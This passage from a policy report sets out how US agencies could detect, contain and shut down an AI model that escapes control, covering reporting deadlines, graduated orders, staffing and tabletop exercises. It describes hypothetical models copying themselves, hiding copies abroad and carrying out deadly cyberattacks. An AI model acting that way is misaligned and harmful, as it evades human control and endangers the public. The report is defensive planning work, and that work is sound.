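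The mandate should specify when disaster managers join the response and when they take the lead. They should join as soon as an essential service fails, a governor asks for help or officials start to consider a shutdown that could cause either. They should take the lead when testers have confirmed that the model is contained. Under the October practices, companies should verify containment before they let agents resume work, and officials could use the same check. The outgoing team would hand over a short written list of the copies still missing, the orders in force and the services that depend on the model. It would stay on call in case the model reappears.

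### Reports, orders and appeals

The mandate can either ask companies to report or require them to. The October practices ask companies to notify the government. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House task force had told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This warning may persuade a company that depends on the government's goodwill, but it doesn't create a legal duty.

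A statute should require a brief call within a few hours of discovery and a fuller report after 72 hours. One office should receive both and copy them to the other agencies, including the FBI. The call need only cover what happened, whether it is still happening and whom to call back. A short deadline will produce some false alarms, but sorting through them does less harm than learning three days late that a model is spreading. Until Congress acts, an executive order could set up the hotline and make reporting a condition of federal contracts.

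The statute should let officials issue orders of increasing severity, from making a company preserve evidence or suspend one account to making it isolate the model, slow it down or switch it off. Officials should have to choose the mildest order that would work and check first which essential services it would interrupt. A power limited to full shutdown would be simpler to write, but officials would hesitate to use it on a model that hospitals need. The statute should also cover data centres and cloud companies.

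A developer could challenge an order before or after it takes effect. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand gives the best protection against abuse but may delay the order by hours. As a compromise, surveillance law lets the Attorney General approve a foreign-intelligence wiretap at once in an emergency but requires an application to a special court within seven days. An AI statute could similarly let an order start immediately and require the government to defend it before a judge within three days. H.R. 9917 instead leaves it to the company to sue while the order stays in force.

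### Expiry and money

Orders that expire quickly force officials to justify each renewal. A first order might last 72 hours and each renewal up to 15 days, the limit that already applies to the Energy secretary's emergency orders to utilities. But an order could lapse while a copy of the AI system was still hidden somewhere, so renewal should be easy when testers report that containment is incomplete.

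The statute itself should last much longer. A law that expires every few years makes Congress revisit a fast-changing subject, but it can lapse if Congress is late to renew it, as the 2015 information-sharing act has done repeatedly. A required review every three years would serve the same purpose without putting the hotline at risk.

Annual budgets are the normal way to fund a federal function, and they give Congress control. The alternative is to charge developers fees, as New York's financial regulator does with the industries it supervises. During an emergency, the function needs money it can spend the same day. One model is a fund created by a 2021 law, which the homeland security secretary can use after declaring a significant cyber incident. Congress gave that fund $100 million over five years. An interagency body would be harder to fund because Congress's yearly spending laws generally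 stop several agencies from jointly funding one without specific approval.

Someone also has to bear the cost of a mistaken order. Automatic compensation would make officials too cautious about issuing orders, while no compensation would give companies more reason to resist them. Congress could limit compensation to orders that a court found unreasonable on the evidence available at the time.

| Clause | What an executive order can supply | What needs a statute |
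|---|---|---|
| Definition and declaration | Alert levels for federal agencies | A trigger for powers over companies |
| Lead and handover | Roles within agencies' existing powers | Moving a power that Congress gave to a named official |
| Reporting | A hotline; reporting terms in federal contracts | A duty on every developer; legal protection for callers |
| Orders | Requests to companies; directives to agencies | Binding orders to developers and data centres |
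| Challenge | Internal review | Court review with short deadlines |
| Expiry | End dates for alerts | Guaranteed end dates for binding orders |
| Money | Lending staff within existing budgets | New funds, fees and compensation |

### A split design with DHS in charge

In the first design, DHS gives the orders and CAISI advises. Developers, victims and worried employees would call the DHS operations centre, and the duty officer would alert CAISI within 15 minutes. CAISI's testers would examine the model and, within six hours, give the homeland security secretary a written opinion on what the model had done, whether it could do worse and how confident they were. CISA would warn other network owners in the meantime.

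The secretary would sign any order, CISA would check that the company had obeyed it, and FEMA would handle the effects. CAISI would have a legal right to see models and logs during an alert, but no power to fine anyone. DHS couldn't use information a company had volunteered to CAISI as grounds for a penalty. An investigator outside both departments would review the response afterwards. Most of this needs a statute. Until Congress passes one, DHS could do little more than run the hotline.

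Decisions could stall if CAISI kept asking for more time. To prevent this, the DHS secretary should decide once the six hours are up, whether or not CAISI has given its opinion. The Commerce secretary could also try to hold back or soften the testers' findings, so CAISI's director should be able to send them directly to DHS.

A worse deadlock would arise if CAISI thought a model was dangerous and the homeland security secretary refused to act. The dispute should then go to the president, who would have two hours to decide. If he didn't, the law would require the secretary to order, for 24 hours, the mildest measure that could stop the model from spreading. This default would sometimes interrupt a harmless model, so it should exempt uses on which lives depend. If instead the secretary wanted a shutdown and CAISI thought the model was safe, the shutdown order should lapse after 24 hours unless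 the president confirmed it.

### A split design with the White House in charge

In the second design, a Senate-confirmed White House coordinator would lead, with the directors of CISA and CAISI as standing deputies. The CISA director would handle containment and contact with victims, and the CAISI director would handle the technical assessment. Calls would still go to the DHS operations centre. Once a call became an alert, the coordinator would brief the president and bring in the FBI, the Pentagon or the Energy Department as needed.

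Some senators have already asked for a similar division of work in cyber defence. In a November letter to Jay Clayton, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged his task force to bring together agencies, AI developers and infrastructure operators to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. NIST would write guidance and evaluation methods for defensive AI tools, and CISA would speed up their use. The letter is about building defences over months, so it doesn't settle who would command whom in an emergency.

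The president could set up most of this design with an executive order, but the coordinator couldn't sign a shutdown order unless Congress gave the post that power. If Congress gave it to the homeland security secretary instead, the coordinator and the secretary could disagree. The president should settle any dispute within two hours, and the same 24-hour default should apply if the president doesn't.

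The deputies could also disagree, for instance if CISA's director wanted to disconnect a server and CAISI's director wanted to keep watching the model. CAISI should have the final say on what the model is doing, and CISA on how to contain it. Disconnecting a server is containment, so CISA would decide, but it would first give CAISI a few minutes to copy the evidence.

The design's greatest weakness is its dependence on one person, the coordinator. The CISA deputy should take charge if the coordinator doesn't answer within 30 minutes, and should already be in charge if the post is vacant. The deputies also have their own bosses, so the president's order should bar department secretaries from countermanding them during an emergency without going through him.

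### Finding enough experts in a crisis

Both designs would need more AI experts than the government employs. In 2025, CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report published that year by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), found that even the faster ways of hiring usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several more months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year.

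LawAI identified three legal routes for bringing in outside experts quickly. All three can allow the experts to work only when needed, so an agency could complete the paperwork beforehand and call them up later.

| Route | Who can join | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually three to six months | Excludes companies and independent researchers |
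| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | Potentially fast, but internal reviews can slow it | Experts can't do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages |
| Schedule A appointment | Varies; some categories are open to almost anyone | Weeks or months | The government pays the full salary; some categories have short time limits |

The first route suits groups like METR and Redwood Research, which examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Awkwardly, an agency can't certify a nonprofit as eligible until the agency has a specific person to bring in, but the certification is then permanent and can apply across the government. CAISI or CISA could therefore take one person from each useful nonprofit now to make the next assignment quicker.

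Staff at AI companies are harder to borrow, even those who can get a clearance. Many own shares in their employer, which could create a conflict of interest, and few would sell them for two weeks of public service. Federal conflict rules are looser for "special government employees", who serve for a limited number of days a year, but the rules still apply. Pay is also a problem. A federal consultant could earn at most about $163,000 a year in 2025, while the best-paid AI researchers earn millions. A company may also refuse to lend its experts in a crisis because it needs them itself.

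LawAI made six recommendations:

- list the AI security experts whom agencies already employ;
- create a national reserve of outside experts;
- add crisis terms to contracts and pay some specialists to stay on call;
- create a new hiring route, or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies;
- speed up security clearances, including through temporary ones;
- train the officials who do the hiring.

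LawAI thought only the reserve might be enough on its own. Reservists would get their clearances in advance, train together and have job protection like that of military reservists. LawAI suggested the White House, the Energy Department, DHS or NIST as possible homes, so the reserve doesn't have to be in the same place as the emergency function. The Energy Department already keeps nuclear experts on call in a similar way.

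LawAI relied on interviews and legal analysis, and nobody has yet tried such a reserve for AI. The mandate should therefore set a target that can be tested in an exercise, such as having 30 cleared experts at work within 24 hours. It should also set aside unclassified tasks, such as studying the developer's logs, so that foreign researchers can help.

### Testing the mandate by exercise

A good exercise would start late on a Friday with a call from a hosting company that doesn't know who has attacked it. A few hours later, an AI developer would report that some test agents had stopped responding. Players would have to connect the two reports, find out whether the model had copied itself and decide whether to isolate it. The organisers could then reveal that a hospital group used the same model and that one copy was running abroad.

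Players should use the real phone numbers and list of officials, including any vacancies. The organisers should run the scenario at least once without warning, because a hotline that works on the day of a planned exercise may not work on a holiday weekend. The time limits below are starting proposals, which the organisers should tighten or relax after the first few attempts.

| Step | Time limit | What to measure |
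|---|---|---|
| First notice | 4 hours after the developer or victim discovers the incident | Hours until the lead agency knows |
| Sharing the call | 15 minutes | Number of agencies told, and how many had heard already |
| First technical opinion | 6 hours | Whether testers got access, and what they got wrong |
| Decision on an order | 1 hour after the opinion | Number of approvals it needed |
| Delivery of the order | 30 minutes | Whether the engineer on duty could read it and check that it was real |
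| Warning to other possible victims | 12 hours | Share of owners reached |
| Verified assessment | 72 hours | Hours until someone independent of the developer confirms the facts |

Speed alone is a poor measure of performance in an exercise, because players can meet every deadline by ordering a shutdown in response to every alert. Some exercises should therefore be false alarms, and outside evaluators should check whether the players noticed.

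### What past exercises found

Officials have rehearsed AI incidents several times. In June 2024 CISA held a four-hour exercise with more than 50 AI experts, according to SecurityWeek, that simulated a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system. A second exercise followed, and CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says that lessons from both would go into a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. This was useful practice for network defenders, but the first exercise dealt with incidents that threatened the security of an AI system or the systems connected to it, so it was a weaker test of what to do when the model itself is the attacker.

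In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested that case by running the same two-hour scenario four times for RAND, with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former officials. The participants played a cabinet-level committee responding to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they didn't know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that rogue AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

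The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A mandate could approve those steps in advance, so that nobody has to wait to learn who was responsible.

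They also wanted faster analysis of AI models and a detailed response plan, and said the country had neither. The exercise began with everyone already at the cabinet table, so it couldn't test whether a warning would have reached them. The current officials in RAND's exercise came from the Pentagon, State, Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence agencies. DHS, which would give the orders under H.R. 9917, isn't on that list.

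European officials had similar trouble in table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against a company that their government had funded meant admitting a mistake. This is good evidence for written triggers and independent testers, but it offers little guidance on which department should employ the testers.

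Other exercises give briefer support:

- The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington in which people from government, industry and universities faced unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case.
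- At a NATO exercise, an observer found that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other", according to FDD (2026). Many participants joined remotely, and they struggled to coordinate across time zones.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a RAND exercise about biological misuse. The capabilities it proposed include early warning systems for disease and better monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads.

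CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a newer method, in which members of two House committees played the American government in a Taiwan crisis and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played Beijing. An AI opponent can respond to players at any hour, which would help in testing a night desk. But its behaviour depends on how its designers trained it, so players shouldn't treat its moves as a forecast.

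The federal government also has a regular exercise it could use. In October 2026 the council of agencies' chief information security officers was preparing its second governmentwide exercise, according to MeriTalk. The organisers could include an AI developer and CAISI's testers, then run the same scenario under both split designs and compare the times.

### Signs that the placement is failing

A bad placement can go unnoticed for years if no emergency tests it. Congress and the function's own staff can watch for these signs:

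- The lead post, or the head tester's, stays vacant for more than 90 days. CAISI and CISA would both fail this test at the end of 2026.
- The testers go quiet. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's public reports had stopped.
- The budget doesn't match the job. CAISI gets about an eighth as much money as its British counterpart.
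- Several offices ask developers to report the same events, or developers ring whichever official they happen to know.
- An agency with a role in the response learns of an incident from the press, although the developer or another agency already knew.
- Staff on loan to the function go back to their own agencies and nobody replaces them.
- Officials postpone exercises, or hold them and never fix the problems they find.
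- The hotline receives no reports for months while journalists and outside researchers keep finding incidents.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. The hotline may get few calls because there were few incidents that year, and testers may have security reasons not to publish. The mandate should therefore require GAO to check for these signs every year and to call the hotline unannounced. If the lead post has been vacant for 90 days, the head of the responsible department or White House office should have to tell Congress in writing who would take an emergency call that night.
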